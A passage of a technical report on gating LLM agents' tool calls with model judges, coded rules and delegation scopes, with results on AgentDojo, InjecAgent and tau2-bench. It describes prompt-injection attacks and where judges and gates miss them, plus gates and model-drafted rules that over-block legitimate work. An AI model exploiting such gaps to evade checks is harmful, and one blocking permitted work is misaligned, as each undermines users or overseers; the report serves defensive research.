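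Ray therefore also ran a live agent on AgentDojo, with 949 attempts for each setup. The agent was a small open model with seven billion parameters, and a judge scored every tool call before it ran:

| Gate | Tool calls blocked | Successful attacks, of 949 | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 | 25.4% |
| 7-billion judge, threshold 0.7 | 12% | 30 | 24.3% |
| 3-billion judge, threshold 0.5 | 78% | 4 | 18.0% |

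The smaller judge stopped nearly all the attacks, but mainly by blocking nearly everything. In the simulated office, no attack succeeded even without a gate, yet this judge blocked 85% of calls and reduced the share of tasks completed from 26.4% to 16.3%. The larger judge interfered little with the agent's work, but its effect on attacks was too small to distinguish from chance. The two judges had different thresholds, so the comparison doesn't show that smaller judges are safer.

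Ray then repeated 389 of the attempts in matched pairs. With the smaller judge, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and five succeeded only with it. With the larger judge, 29 succeeded only without the gate and 22 only with it. Some of these differences may be random variation between runs, but Ray also attributes the new successes to the gate, because a refusal can lead the agent to take a different series of actions.

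Repeated attempts also make it more likely that a forbidden action gets through. If a judge misses 10% of forbidden actions and its errors are independent, an agent that proposes five different ones has a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of getting at least one through. A gate can reduce this risk by taking earlier refusals into account. Ray calculated the benefit in an artificial example with one retry, in which a blocked violation often led to another. At the same level of risk, a gate that took the first score into account wrongly blocked an average of 0.55 proposals per episode, compared with 0.86 for a gate that used only the current score and whether this was a retry, and 1.14 for one with a single fixed threshold.

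### Ten forbidden actions in 10,000

Even accurate judges produce mostly false alarms when forbidden actions are rare. Suppose the assistant proposes 10,000 emails and 10 of them are forbidden. The company's judge has a miss rate of 10% and a false-alarm rate of 1%:

| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Permitted | About 100 | About 9,890 | 9,990 |

The judge catches nine of the ten forbidden emails, but only nine of its 109 or so alarms are correct. In general, if *q* is the share of actions that are forbidden, β the miss rate and α the false-alarm rate, the share of correct alarms is:

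q(1 − β) / [q(1 − β) + (1 − q)α]

With q at 0.001, only about 8% of blocked emails are actually forbidden. A person who reviews every blocked email would therefore find more than nine in ten harmless, which can cause approval fatigue. Reducing the miss rate to zero would hardly change the proportion, because it would catch only one more forbidden email. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would leave about ten false alarms, so nearly half of the blocked emails would be forbidden.

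Overall accuracy doesn't show this problem, because a check that allowed every email would be right 99.9% of the time. *SafePred* (2026) compared four guardrails that labelled each step of recorded runs as safe or unsafe. Their accuracy ranged from 78.9% to 90.6%, and their false-alarm rates from 2.5% to 6.2%. At those false-alarm rates, the company would block about 250 to 620 permitted emails out of 10,000.

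With auto mode's false-alarm rate of 0.4% and miss rate of 17%, the company would catch about eight of the ten forbidden emails and block about 40 permitted ones. But Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that the miss rate was 81% in a test with 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios, partly because many risky changes never reached the classifier.

### Two judges with the same blind spots

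A company might add a second judge to catch forbidden email that the first one misses. If each judge misses 10% and either can block an action, the share that gets past both will be 1% (0.1 × 0.1) only if the judges' errors are independent.

Suppose there are 1,000 forbidden emails, of which the first judge misses 100. If the second judge's errors are independent, it misses 10 of those 100. If both judges find the same emails difficult, it might miss 50, and if they make identical mistakes, it misses all 100 and adds nothing. For two judges with the same miss rate β and a correlation φ between their misses, the share that gets past both is:

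β² + φβ(1 − β)

A correlation of zero gives 1%, and a correlation of one gives 10%.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how strongly judges' errors correlate. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate, for instance whether one contradicts the other. Kohli took the majority answer of 100 people as correct. On the main set of 1,000 items, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. If the two email judges had the same correlation, about 4.5% of forbidden emails would get past both, more than four times as many as the simple calculation gives.

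Kohli converts the correlation into an effective number of independent judges with a standard formula, where *k* is the number of judges:

k / [1 + (k − 1)φ] = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

All nine models were wrong on 51 items, although independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Their unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time. The majority vote scored 72.0% on the main set, about the same as the best single model's 71.8%, and did worse than that model on two other sets. The items came from datasets chosen to study human disagreement, so the models' errors might overlap less on clear violations by an agent.

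Using different kinds of judges doesn't reliably prevent shared errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges provided as much evidence as 3.51 independent ones, and shared errors remained across model families and prompt styles. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that specialised scoring models and general language models made many of the same mistakes. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), errors overlap more among accurate models, so a second judge may add less when both are good than when both are poor.

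Some errors differ between models. Weng and colleagues found that rewording the policy changed different judges' verdicts in different cases, with very little overlap. A second judge could therefore help with mistakes caused by the policy's wording, but would probably help less with emails that are hard to interpret. For those emails, a check that uses other information, such as a program that looks up whether the recipient is the user's doctor, is likely to help more.

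A second judge also adds false alarms. If each judge wrongly blocks 1% of permitted emails, the two together block just under 2% when their errors are independent, and less when they tend to block the same emails. The company would have to review up to twice as many harmless emails.

### Why companies still use judges

Supporters of model judges accept that the judges make mistakes but point out that they are improving. In Weng and colleagues' tests, rewording the policy had no measurable effect on GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable judge, beyond the variation in its answers between identical runs. But 31% of its changed verdicts were on clear cases, where equivalent wording should have made no difference.

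Model judges can agree closely with experts when they have enough information. In *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026), GPT-4o assessed 250 recorded runs by agents that operate a computer, after the outcomes were known, and its verdicts matched those of human experts in 97.6% of cases. A gate has less information because it has to decide before an action is carried out.

A human reviewer isn't necessarily better than a model. In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, the human testers' block rate changed with the length of the session, while the classifier's stayed the same. Even a model judge that misses 10% of forbidden emails would cut ten leaks to one. Code alone can't do this when the rule depends on what a text means.

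Having code look up the recipient first also reduces false alarms. Suppose 9,500 of the 10,000 emails go to recipients on the approved list. The judge then reads only the remaining 500, which include all ten forbidden emails. With the same error rates, it still catches nine of the ten and lets one through, but it wrongly blocks only about five emails, so a person reviews 14 emails instead of 109.

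## Which rules can be written as code, and what they cost

Code that checks whether a recipient is on the approved list always gives the right answer, provided the list is right. Some of the email assistant's rules consist entirely of checks like this, but the rule on personal data doesn't. Computer scientists worked out much of the theory behind this difference before language models existed.

### Violations that happen at a definite point

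In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider studied monitors that watch a program step by step and stop it if the next step would break a policy. Such a monitor has a record of what the program has done so far, but no information about what the program will do later or would have done in other circumstances. Schneider proved that these monitors can enforce only safety properties.

A safety property is a rule that something bad never happens, where every violation occurs at a definite step and nothing afterwards can repair it. Let P be the set of all runs that obey the rule, and let x be a run that breaks it. Then:

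x ∉ P ⇒ there is a step n such that x₁x₂…xₙy ∉ P for every continuation y

The daily cap is a safety property. Once the assistant has transferred 550 euros to the plumber on Monday, Monday's transfers exceed 500 euros whatever it does next. Schneider's example is a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor for this rule needs only two states. It starts in one that permits sending and switches to the other when the program reads a file, after which it stops any attempt to send.

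A rule that customers must eventually receive the service they paid for is not a safety property. The seller could always deliver later, so a monitor can never detect a violation. A deadline would make violations detectable, but it wouldn't necessarily make the rule enforceable. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait longer than a set number of seconds for a resource, which is a safety property that a monitor can't enforce because stopping the program doesn't stop the clock. For the same reason, a gate can prevent the assistant from paying too much but can't make it pay an invoice on time.

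A monitor cannot enforce information-flow rules exactly, because it observes only one run of the program. Whether a secret influenced an email depends on what the program would have written if the secret had been different. The monitor can therefore enforce only a stricter rule, which also blocks some emails that reveal nothing about the secret. FIDES, Microsoft's label-tracking system, does this with its broad labels.

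### Holding an action back

A monitor can enforce more rules if it can delay actions. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) analyses a monitor called an edit automaton, which can suppress a program's action and carry it out later, while reporting to the program that the action succeeded. Databases use a similar method for transactions. To move money between two accounts, a database prepares both changes and makes neither visible until both are ready.

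Ligatti and colleagues give the example of a rule that a program that does anything must eventually perform an audit. A monitor that can only stop the program would have to stop its first action, even though an audit might follow. An edit automaton can withhold every action until the program performs the audit, then release them all. They proved that edit automata can enforce every safety property that simpler monitors can, along with many rules of this kind.

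This method depends on being able to fake an action's result. Ligatti and colleagues acknowledge that a monitor can't fake sending an email, wait for the reply, and then block the email. Most of the assistant's work has this problem. The plumber can't answer an email that is still in the outbox, and the bank doesn't issue a payment reference until it receives the transfer. The company could delay emails for ten minutes, but the assistant would have to wait too if its next step depended on the reply.

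### What a gate can enforce exactly

Ray extends this theory to gates that have to decide before an irreversible action takes effect. Such a gate must be sound, meaning that no series of proposals can lead to a violation, and transparent, meaning that it never blocks or changes anything while the agent's proposals obey the policy. A gate that blocks every call is sound but not transparent.

Ray's Theorem 1 identifies the policies for which a gate can be both. For a policy P that at least one run obeys:

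a (T; Π)-gate can enforce P ⇔ P is a safety property and Good(P) ∈ RA[T; Π]

- Good(P) is the set of all finite histories that don't yet contain a violation.
- Π is a fixed list of yes-or-no facts that the gate can look up. The theorem assumes that the answers are always correct.
- T is the set of comparisons the gate can make, for example between an amount and a limit.
- RA[T; Π] is everything that a register automaton can recognise with those facts and comparisons. A register automaton is a simple machine with a fixed set of states, some stored values and, in Ray's version, counters such as one for each recipient.

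A gate can enforce a rule if and only if each violation happens at a definite point and the gate has enough information to detect that point in advance.

One half of the proof shows how to build a gate that runs the automaton alongside the agent and refuses any action that would take the automaton into a violation. The other half shows why a gate can enforce only safety properties. If a rule isn't a safety property, it forbids some run that, at every step, could still have turned into a permitted one. A transparent gate has to allow each of those steps, so it allows the whole run.

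Ray's counterexample is the rule that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation. Suppose the assistant must email each supplier to confirm a payment, and it now proposes to pay the plumber:

| | The assistant would later confirm | The assistant would never confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Gate allows the payment | The run obeys the rule | The run breaks the rule, and the money is gone |
| Gate blocks the payment | The gate has blocked a legitimate payment | The run obeys the rule |

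The gate has to decide before anyone can tell which column applies, so it can't be both sound and transparent. An edit automaton could hold the payment until the assistant proposed the confirmation, but Ray's gate can't delay actions. Letting the gate replace the payment with another action doesn't help either.

The company could instead change the rule to forbid any new payment while an earlier one is unconfirmed. This is a safety property, and the gate only has to store whether a confirmation is outstanding. There would never be more than one unconfirmed payment, but if a confirmation failed, all other suppliers would have to wait.

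### The email assistant's three rules

All three of the assistant's rules are safety properties, including the one on personal data, because a leak happens when a particular email goes out. They differ in what the gate needs to find out:

| Rule | What the gate stores | What it tests | Can code decide it exactly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily cap | A total for each recipient and day | Total so far + proposed amount ≤ 500 | Yes, with a trusted clock |
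| Revocation | One yes or no | Whether the user has revoked access | Yes |
| Personal data | The approved list | Whether the recipient is on the list and whether the email contains personal data | Only the part about the recipient |

In practice, a fallible judge decides whether an email contains personal data, so the theorem doesn't cover the third rule. If a program could always tell, that fact could go into Π and the theorem would cover this rule too.

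The company can do without the judge by adopting a stricter rule, such as no emails to anyone who isn't on the list. As Schneider points out, a monitor that enforces a stricter policy also enforces the original one. Code can apply this rule without error, but the assistant couldn't email a new plumber for a quote until someone had added him to the list.

### Checking a set of rules in advance

A company with many rules may want to check whether a particular rule can ever block anything. Ray proves that no program can check this for every rule set if the rules may use two counters that can go up or down and be tested for zero. Two such counters are enough to simulate any computer program, and no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will ever finish. The proof limits only what a company can find out about these rules beforehand, and a gate can still apply them to each action.

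A program can always find the answer for a simpler class of rules, in which counters only go up and each test compares one counter with a fixed number. The problem is then in PSPACE, so the memory needed grows at most polynomially with the length of the rules, although the calculation may take a long time.

The daily cap belongs to this class. With a cap of 500 euros and payments in whole euros, the program needs to consider only 502 totals, from 0 to 500 and "more than 500", because all totals above the cap have the same effect. It also needs to consider only one supplier, because the suppliers' totals are independent. If the company subtracted refunds from the total, the counter could go down and Ray's result would no longer guarantee an answer.

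### Gates on an airline's booking tools

The theory doesn't show how often agents break such rules or what happens to their work when a gate stops them. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tested both on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers. In its 50 airline tasks, the agent receives a written policy and tools that change a database of bookings. The cancellation tool checks that a booking exists but not whether the policy allows the cancellation.

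With OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the agent, 78% of the failures were silent, meaning the database was wrong at the end but no tool had reported an error.

Reddy and colleagues wrote four gates as short Python functions. Each one reads the proposed call and the current database, then either allows the call or rejects it with a reason:

- The cancellation gate rejects a cancellation unless the fare, the time since booking, the insurance and the flights already taken make the booking eligible.
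- The baggage gate rejects changes that charge for the wrong number of bags or remove bags against the policy.
- The passenger gate rejects any change to the number of passengers.
- The read-first gate rejects a change to a record that the agent hasn't looked up in the current session.

The table gives the share of attempts in which the agent completed the task:

| Agent | Attempts per setup | Without gates | With gates | 95% interval for the gain, in percentage points |
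|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 250 | 29.6% | 42.0% | 4.0 to 21.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini, repeated with new random seeds | 750 | 30.8% | 43.1% | 4.1 to 21.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 250 | 61.2% | 71.6% | 0.4 to 20.8 |

The gates improved task completion because a forbidden change usually left the database in a state that failed the task, whereas after a rejection the agent could try something else. Most of the gain came from the 26 tasks on which a gate rejected something, where GPT-4o-mini's success rate rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24 tasks, it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, which could be chance. The agent also became more consistent, with the share of tasks it completed in all five attempts rising from 8% to 26%.

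In one task, the customer lies about the booking to get a cancellation. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1 handled it correctly in all 16 attempts with the gates, and in at most one of 16 without them. The lie can persuade a model, but the gate takes the facts from the database. In another task, GPT-4o-mini kept proposing changes that a gate rejected and failed all five attempts, so correctly blocking a change doesn't ensure that the agent finds an acceptable alternative.

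GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024 and is much weaker than current models, but the run with GPT-5.2 suggests that gates can also help a stronger agent. A gate rejected something in 43 of the 250 attempts, and success on those tasks rose from 33.3% to 66.7%. But nobody has repeated this run, and the true gain could be close to zero. Some of the rejections may also have been mistakes, and three of the tasks had worse results with the gates than without. GPT-5.2 is no longer a current model either, so the size of the gain for today's models is unknown. A better model will probably propose fewer forbidden cancellations, but a correct gate will still block any it proposes.

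### How precise each gate was

A gate's precision is the share of its blocks that were correct. Reddy and colleagues counted a block as correct if the benchmark's reference solution also avoided the change. They pooled the results of several runs and included a fifth gate, on basic-economy bookings, that they had left out of the main experiment:

| Gate | Blocks | Correct | Wrong | Precision | Change in success when removed, in points |
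|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | 161 | 161 | 0 | 100% | −2 |
| Read-first | 90 | 70 | 20 | 78% | +3 |
| Baggage | 42 | 2 | 40 | 5% | +3 |
| Basic economy | 18 | 15 | 3 | 83% | +6 |
| Passengers | 9 | 9 | 0 | 100% | +4 |

The baggage gate is as deterministic as the cancellation gate, but it was wrong 40 times out of 42. A company should therefore test each gate separately before letting it block anything.

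Reddy and colleagues attribute almost all of the improvement to the cancellation gate. The gate's precision supports this, but removing it from the five gates lowered success by only two points. That drop is small compared with the uncertainty in the main results, so the last column is weak evidence about any single gate.

Reddy and colleagues wrote the gates from the airline's policy and tested them on one fixed set of tasks, so the gates might do less well on new requests. They also didn't test whether stating the same four rules more forcefully in the prompt would have helped. The gain also depended on the choice of tasks, and was 30 points instead of 12 on eight tasks selected for this type of failure.

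### Where tools already enforce the rules

Reddy and colleagues also ran two tests in which they expected gates to add little. In τ²-bench's retail tasks, the tools already reject many forbidden actions, such as cancelling an order that is no longer pending. On eight of these tasks, success was 62.5% without gates and 57.8% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Much of the drop came from a programming error that made one gate block corrected requests the tool would have accepted. On BFCL, a benchmark of tool calls, a gate that checked whether the requested tools existed never fired in 200 cases.

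Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, reached a less discouraging result on all 114 retail tasks. They used Gemma 4, an open model from Google with 26 billion parameters, and measured violations with separate hand-written rules, so that the gate didn't grade itself:

| Tasks | Gate | Changes that broke the policy | Tasks completed | Tasks completed without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | No | 66.3% | 39.2% | 32.4% |
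| Airline | Yes | 2.6% | 47.6% | 47.6% |
| Retail | No | 30.8% | 52.4% | 41.0% |
| Retail | Yes | 6.9% | 50.2% | 47.8% |

In most violations, the agent made a change without first getting the customer's confirmation. A retail tool that has access only to the order can't check for confirmation, because that is in the conversation. A tool can therefore enforce some of a company's rules, but others are left to the model.

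With the retail gate, the agent completed slightly fewer tasks, but the difference could be chance. In the airline tasks, the gate blocked 226 proposed changes. The agent made only a third as many changes as before but completed at least as many tasks.

Yu and colleagues read the policy as requiring a customer to confirm each change separately, and the violation rates depend on that reading. If one "yes" covers several changes announced together, the rates without a gate fall to 36.8% for the airline and 13.6% for the shop. The gate still reduces these to 2.6% and 5.3%.

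### Models that draft the rules

Reddy and colleagues wrote their gates by hand, which is practical for four rules but expensive for hundreds. *ActPlane* (2026) describes a system that enforces rules through the operating system, and reports that GPT-5.5 translated 607 written policies into the system's rule language for $0.028 each. An engineer would cost roughly $11 per rule. Every translation compiled on the first or second attempt, which shows only that the rules were valid code.

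Measured error rates vary widely. In *AgentSpec* (2025), a model wrote rules for agents that act in a physical environment. Yu and colleagues cite a precision of 95.6% and a recall of 71.0% for these rules, so few of their alarms were false, but they missed 29% of the cases they should have caught. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026), a model drafted 16 rules for the τ²-bench airline tasks in a single call, and the rules gave the right answer in 32 of 33 hand-written tests.

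Yu and colleagues examined the mistakes in more detail. Their program, NOMOS, turns a policy document into rules in four steps:

1. Code divides the document into clauses.
2. A model proposes rules for each clause. It has to choose their conditions from a list that people have prepared, such as "the user has confirmed". It does this five times, and NOMOS later keeps only the rules that appear in a majority of the attempts.
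3. Code checks each proposed rule against the list of tools and their arguments, and repairs or rejects any that can't work.
4. Code writes out the remaining rules, each with the policy sentence it came from.

The check in step 3 found defects in 29 of 79 proposed airline rules (37%) and 7 of 53 retail rules (13%). One retail clause requires the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of the conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool, including the two that authenticate customers, until the customer was authenticated, so the agent could never have used any tool. Some airline rules required the customer's approval just to look up a flight. After NOMOS repaired or removed the faulty rules and merged duplicates, ten airline rules and five retail rules remained.

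A larger model made some of the same kinds of mistakes. One of its rules would have blocked every call to all 14 airline tools. In Yu and colleagues' tests, the rules that Gemma drafted and NOMOS checked did not perform significantly worse than 16 hand-written ones, but the sample was too small to show that they were equally good.

### Checking what a rule means

A rule can pass all these checks and still be the opposite of what the company intended. In a third set of tasks, for a phone company, the policy requires the agent to check that a bill is overdue before it sends a payment request. The model drafted a rule that forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues found the mistake by applying the rule to recorded runs in which the agent had completed its task without a gate. The rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in those runs.

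The email assistant's company could do the same with last year's payments. If a new rule would have blocked most of them, it probably contains a mistake. This test is less useful for finding rules that are too weak, because a rule that never blocks anything looks harmless on ordinary payments.

Another method is to translate the rule back into ordinary language. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), a model receives the formal rule without the original sentence and describes what the rule means. The system then compares this description with the original sentence. It also checks that every requirement in the policy has a rule.

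*Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) measured how well a model finds mistakes in drafted access rules. The researchers inserted 650 errors, such as the wrong person or action, or a permission turned into a prohibition. The model found 94.6% of them overall, and between 86.7% and 100% of each type. But the most common real error was a permission or duty that the drafting model had not turned into a proper rule, so the checking model had nothing to check. A separate program looked for these gaps. One of its checks flagged 11 sentences, and ten of them contained real errors.

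None of these checks can settle what an unclear policy means. *Executable Governance for AI* (2025) acknowledges that ambiguous or context-dependent language can lead a model to draft incomplete or incorrect rules. It concludes that people still need to oversee the work where mistakes would be serious. If an assistant has only three rules, a person can write them. Having a model draft the rules saves more work when a company has hundreds, but someone still has to review each draft.

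### Incomplete rules and short lists

Critics of rule engines argue that no list of rules is complete. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which itself enforces rules with code, concedes that "determinism is not the same as correctness" and that a missing exception can still lead to a wrong decision. In Yu and colleagues' results, for example, 40 retail changes still broke the policy with the gate in place, and 21 of them fell under two clauses for which NOMOS had produced no rule.

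Even a correct rule can miss some ways of doing what it forbids. Schneider notes that a rule against sending messages works only if the monitor recognises every way to send one, including ways hidden deep inside the system.

Supporters reply that the rules only have to cover a short list of severe actions, and that a few broad ones can do this. Yu and colleagues tested the idea on AgentDojo's simulated bank. Their policy allowed payments only to people the user had named or already dealt with, and allowed changes to payments or login details only at the user's request. It produced three rules. Without a gate, 46.5% of attacks succeeded. With the three rules, none of 288 did, although the attackers had nine different goals. Seven of those goals depended on whether the user had named the target.

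The benchmark has no written policy, so Yu and colleagues wrote their own, and the attacks they knew about could have influenced it. In eight of the 288 attempts, the policy allowed the agent to send the injected payment to someone the user had paid before. That didn't achieve the attacker's goal, but the user still lost the money.

How much the gate reduces task completion depends on the tasks. In the simulated bank, the agent completed 70.8% of legitimate tasks with the gate and 79.2% without it. With only 16 tasks, this difference could be due to chance. In other parts of AgentDojo, the gate reduced task completion by up to 76 percentage points, because users often asked the agent to act on a name or address that it had to find in a document. Such tasks also lower CaMeL's completion rate.

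The form of a rule determines what happens when information is missing. Yu and colleagues distinguish a prohibition, which blocks an action while some condition holds, from a precondition, which blocks it until some condition holds. Suppose the assistant's gate can't check whether a supplier's account number has recently changed. A prohibition on paying changed accounts lets the payment through, whereas a precondition requiring a confirmed account number fails closed, meaning it blocks the payment.

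The supporters' reply is convincing for the assistant's payments. If the transfer tool is the only one that can move money, the company can require a confirmed account number and cap both each supplier's daily total and the total for all suppliers. Code can enforce all three rules exactly, and they limit the loss even from a fraud nobody foresaw.

Rules written as code are less effective for email, where the harm depends on what the message reveals. A short list can specify who may receive the user's medical records, but it can't identify every sentence that discloses her illness.

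## Whether limits hold when agents delegate and act together

A gate that adds up one assistant's payments can enforce the daily cap exactly. Suppose the company replaces the assistant with a team of agents, in which one reads the mail, another pays for building repairs and a third pays for office supplies. If each payment agent has its own gate and its own total, the plumber, who has done repairs and also sold the office some parts, can receive 1,000 euros in a day even though both gates work correctly.

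Agents acting together can do things that none of them could do alone with its own permissions. If one agent may read the user's bank statement and another may email suppliers, together they can send the statement to a supplier. An agent that delegates a task also often passes on all its authority, so an agent asked only to enter an invoice in a table may be able to pay it.

### Disclosures that add up

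A single agent can also exceed a limit through actions that are each permitted. In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running on the open model Qwen3-30B a calendar task in which the user had consented to only a limited total amount of disclosure. The agent exceeded that limit in 22 of 60 runs.

A guard that compared each action with the agent's declared purpose made almost no difference, and the agent still exceeded the limit on total disclosure in 20 of 60 runs. A guard that counted everything disclosed so far stopped every violation and blocked none of 120 harmless runs. Another model, Gemma-4, never exceeded the limit even without a guard, so how much harm a weak guard allows depends on the agent.

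### Sub-agents with their parent's authority

In computer security, attenuation is the rule that a permission passed to someone else may only shrink. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, examined whether common tools for building agents apply it. They considered four attacks:

- An injected instruction misuses authority that the agent legitimately holds.
- A thief uses a stolen access token.
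- An agent gains permissions that its task doesn't require.
- An attacker takes over a sub-agent that has more access than its task needs.

By default, the frameworks LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen prevented none of these attacks. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, partly prevented the use of stolen tokens. None of the three frameworks is presented as an authorisation system, so developers who want limits have to add them.

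The evidence is uneven because Dantuluri and Sundi ran a scripted agent in LangGraph, but only inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen and read the MCP specification. Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product for enforcing such limits, but they cite an independent audit that reached a similar conclusion about LangGraph.

Dantuluri and Sundi also built a small broker, a program that issues a new token each time one agent delegates to another. The new token covers only the delegated task, expires quickly and works only for the agent that receives it. In 2,000 random scenarios with 8,100 possible actions, a compromised sub-agent could perform all 8,100 with a shared token, but only 1.5 on average with a token from the broker. The size of this difference comes from the artificial environment, but the lower figure wouldn't grow if a company added more tools. They haven't yet tested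 the broker with a live model.

### The Agentic Principal Chain

The broker narrows each agent's permissions but doesn't consider how actions combine. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, proposes a system that does both, the Agentic Principal Chain (APC). Software outside the model keeps a record for each session and checks every proposed action against it. Each agent has a scope with four parts:

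S = (R, A, D, X)

R is the set of resources the agent may use, A the types of action it may take, and D the classes of data it may handle. X lists combinations of action types that must not occur in the same session, such as reading and then emailing. When an agent delegates, APC combines its scope with the scope that the new agent's role allows:

S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

The new agent gets only the resources, actions and data classes that appear in both scopes, and it is bound by every prohibition that appears in either. As a result, no agent further down the chain can gain a permission or remove a prohibition.

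APC also sets a budget with six ceilings, which cover the length of the delegation chain, total risk, irreversible effects, data sensitivity, combinations across domains and computing cost. No delegation can raise a ceiling. To track total risk, the company scores every resource between 0 and 1, and each use of a resource adds its score to the total.

### A chain of three agents

Suppose the user asks the assistant how much she spent on repairs this year. The assistant delegates to a bookkeeping agent, which asks a third agent to read the invoices. The risk scores are 0.1 for an invoice, 0.4 for a bank statement and 0.8 for the bank account.

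The bookkeeping agent's role lets it use invoices, statements and payroll files, and read, email and delete. The assistant has no access to payroll and can't delete, so the bookkeeping agent loses both permissions. It can't pay anyone either, because its role doesn't include payments. The agent inherits one prohibition, and its role adds a second, against reading and deleting in the same session.

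| | Assistant | Bookkeeping agent | Invoice reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | Invoices, statements, bank account | Invoices, statements | Invoices |
| Actions | Read, email, pay | Read, email | Read |
| Data classes | Ordinary, financial | Ordinary, financial | Ordinary |
| Forbidden combinations | Read + email | Read + email, read + delete | Read + email, read + delete |
| Risk ceiling | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
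| Risk used when it starts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Risk remaining | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The assistant opened one invoice before it delegated, which used 0.1. The bookkeeping agent then opened a statement, which used another 0.4. The invoice reader can open one invoice and then has nothing left. If all three agents share one count, the session has now used 0.6 and the assistant has 0.3 left. The assistant can no longer use the bank account, although the account is still in its scope.

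### Two theorems and what they assume

Muruaga's first theorem concerns the resources an agent can still reach, which are those in its scope with a score no higher than its remaining budget. If pᵢ is the agent at position i in the chain, then:

reach(pᵢ) = R(pᵢ) ∩ {r : risk(r) ≤ ceiling(pᵢ) − used(pᵢ)}

reach(pᵢ) ⊆ reach(pᵢ₋₁)

The second line follows because the new agent's resources are a subset of its parent's and its remaining budget is no larger. An attacker who takes over the invoice reader can therefore reach only what the bookkeeping agent could. The proof assumes that each agent inherits the amount its parent has used and that a resource has the same score for every agent. The proof doesn't guarantee that permissions shrink, because a role that allows everything passes on the whole scope.

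The theorem also compares each agent only with its parent. If the assistant starts ten sub-agents and each keeps a separate count from then on, together they can use ten times the remaining budget. The company needs one count for all ten, just as it needs one total for both agents that pay the plumber.

A similar theorem covers combinations of actions. Suppose every forbidden outcome requires at least two types of action, and X contains at least one necessary pair for each outcome. Then no series of actions that APC allows can produce a forbidden outcome. To complete a pair, an agent would have to propose the second action after the first was in the record, and APC would refuse the second action. The proof assumes that APC decides on actions one at a time and that X stays fixed during the session.

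The hardest condition to meet is a complete list, because somebody has to think of every forbidden outcome beforehand. Forbidding pairs can also miss longer sequences, such as when an agent reads a secret file, writes its contents to a shared document and sends that document to a colleague. APC can therefore prohibit longer sequences too.

Useful work often requires a forbidden pair of actions. If the user asks the assistant to send the plumber's invoice to her accountant, it has to read the invoice and then send an email. APC lets the user declare such a purpose before the session starts, which lifts the prohibition on that pair. But an attacker who hid an instruction in the invoice could then get the assistant to use both actions too, and APC would have to rely on its other checks, such as whether the action fits the declared purpose.

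### How APC performed

Muruaga tested APC on the AgentDojo benchmark under the assumption that an attacker already controls the model. After the agent's first legitimate tool call, the test software inserted the attacker's call itself, so the result didn't depend on whether the model resisted. Across 609 combinations of a user task and an attack, APC had these effects:

- Attacks that send data or money out succeeded 75% to 100% of the time without APC, depending on the domain and type of attack, and never with it.
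- Attacks that delete something fell from 38.6% to 4.0%.
- Attacks that change something, such as a calendar entry, fell from 90.5% to 12.1%.

Eighteen attacks still succeeded. In 14 of them, the attacker's action was the same type as the user's task, for example when both created a calendar entry. The other four deleted a file after reading, a pair of actions missing from the list. In another benchmark, InjecAgent, APC blocked all 544 attempts to steal data, but removing a single pair from the list let 39.9% of them through. APC also failed to stop 60.4% of InjecAgent's attacks that needed only one permitted action, such as a harmful payment by an agent that is allowed to pay.

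Legitimate work suffered too. The table gives the share of user tasks completed by an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. In strict mode, APC refused every action that needed a person's approval. In the other mode, the test software simulated a person who approved such actions if they passed every other check.

| Domain | Without APC | Strict mode | With simulated approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 96.2% | 81.5% | 86.7% |
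| Banking | 68.8% | 50.0% | 58.8% |
| Travel | 59.8% | 55.7% | 60.0% |
| Slack | 73.0% | 56.5% | 60.0% |

The average loss was 13.9 percentage points in strict mode and 8.6 with simulated approval. A real person would take time to answer and might approve some attacks.

Progent, which checks individual tool calls, also stopped every attack in a matched comparison and let the agent complete about as many tasks. AgentDojo therefore doesn't show that a record of combinations is better than careful rules for each tool. It also runs only one agent at a time. The evidence on delegation comes from 99 scripted chains of two to eight steps. All of them gave the expected result, but Muruaga designed them to test his own system.

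### DelegateGuard's grants

Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, concentrate on what an agent may pass on. Their system gives each agent a grant, a permission that it cannot forge, like the tickets Hardy proposed for the compiler. A grant has seven parts:

G = ⟨h, p, L, O, S, d, r⟩

The holder h is the agent that may use the grant, and p is the purpose. L lists the labels of the data the holder may carry, O the operations it may perform, and S the destinations it may send data to. The number d limits further delegation, and r records whether someone has revoked the grant.

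An agent can create a grant for another agent only if all these conditions hold:

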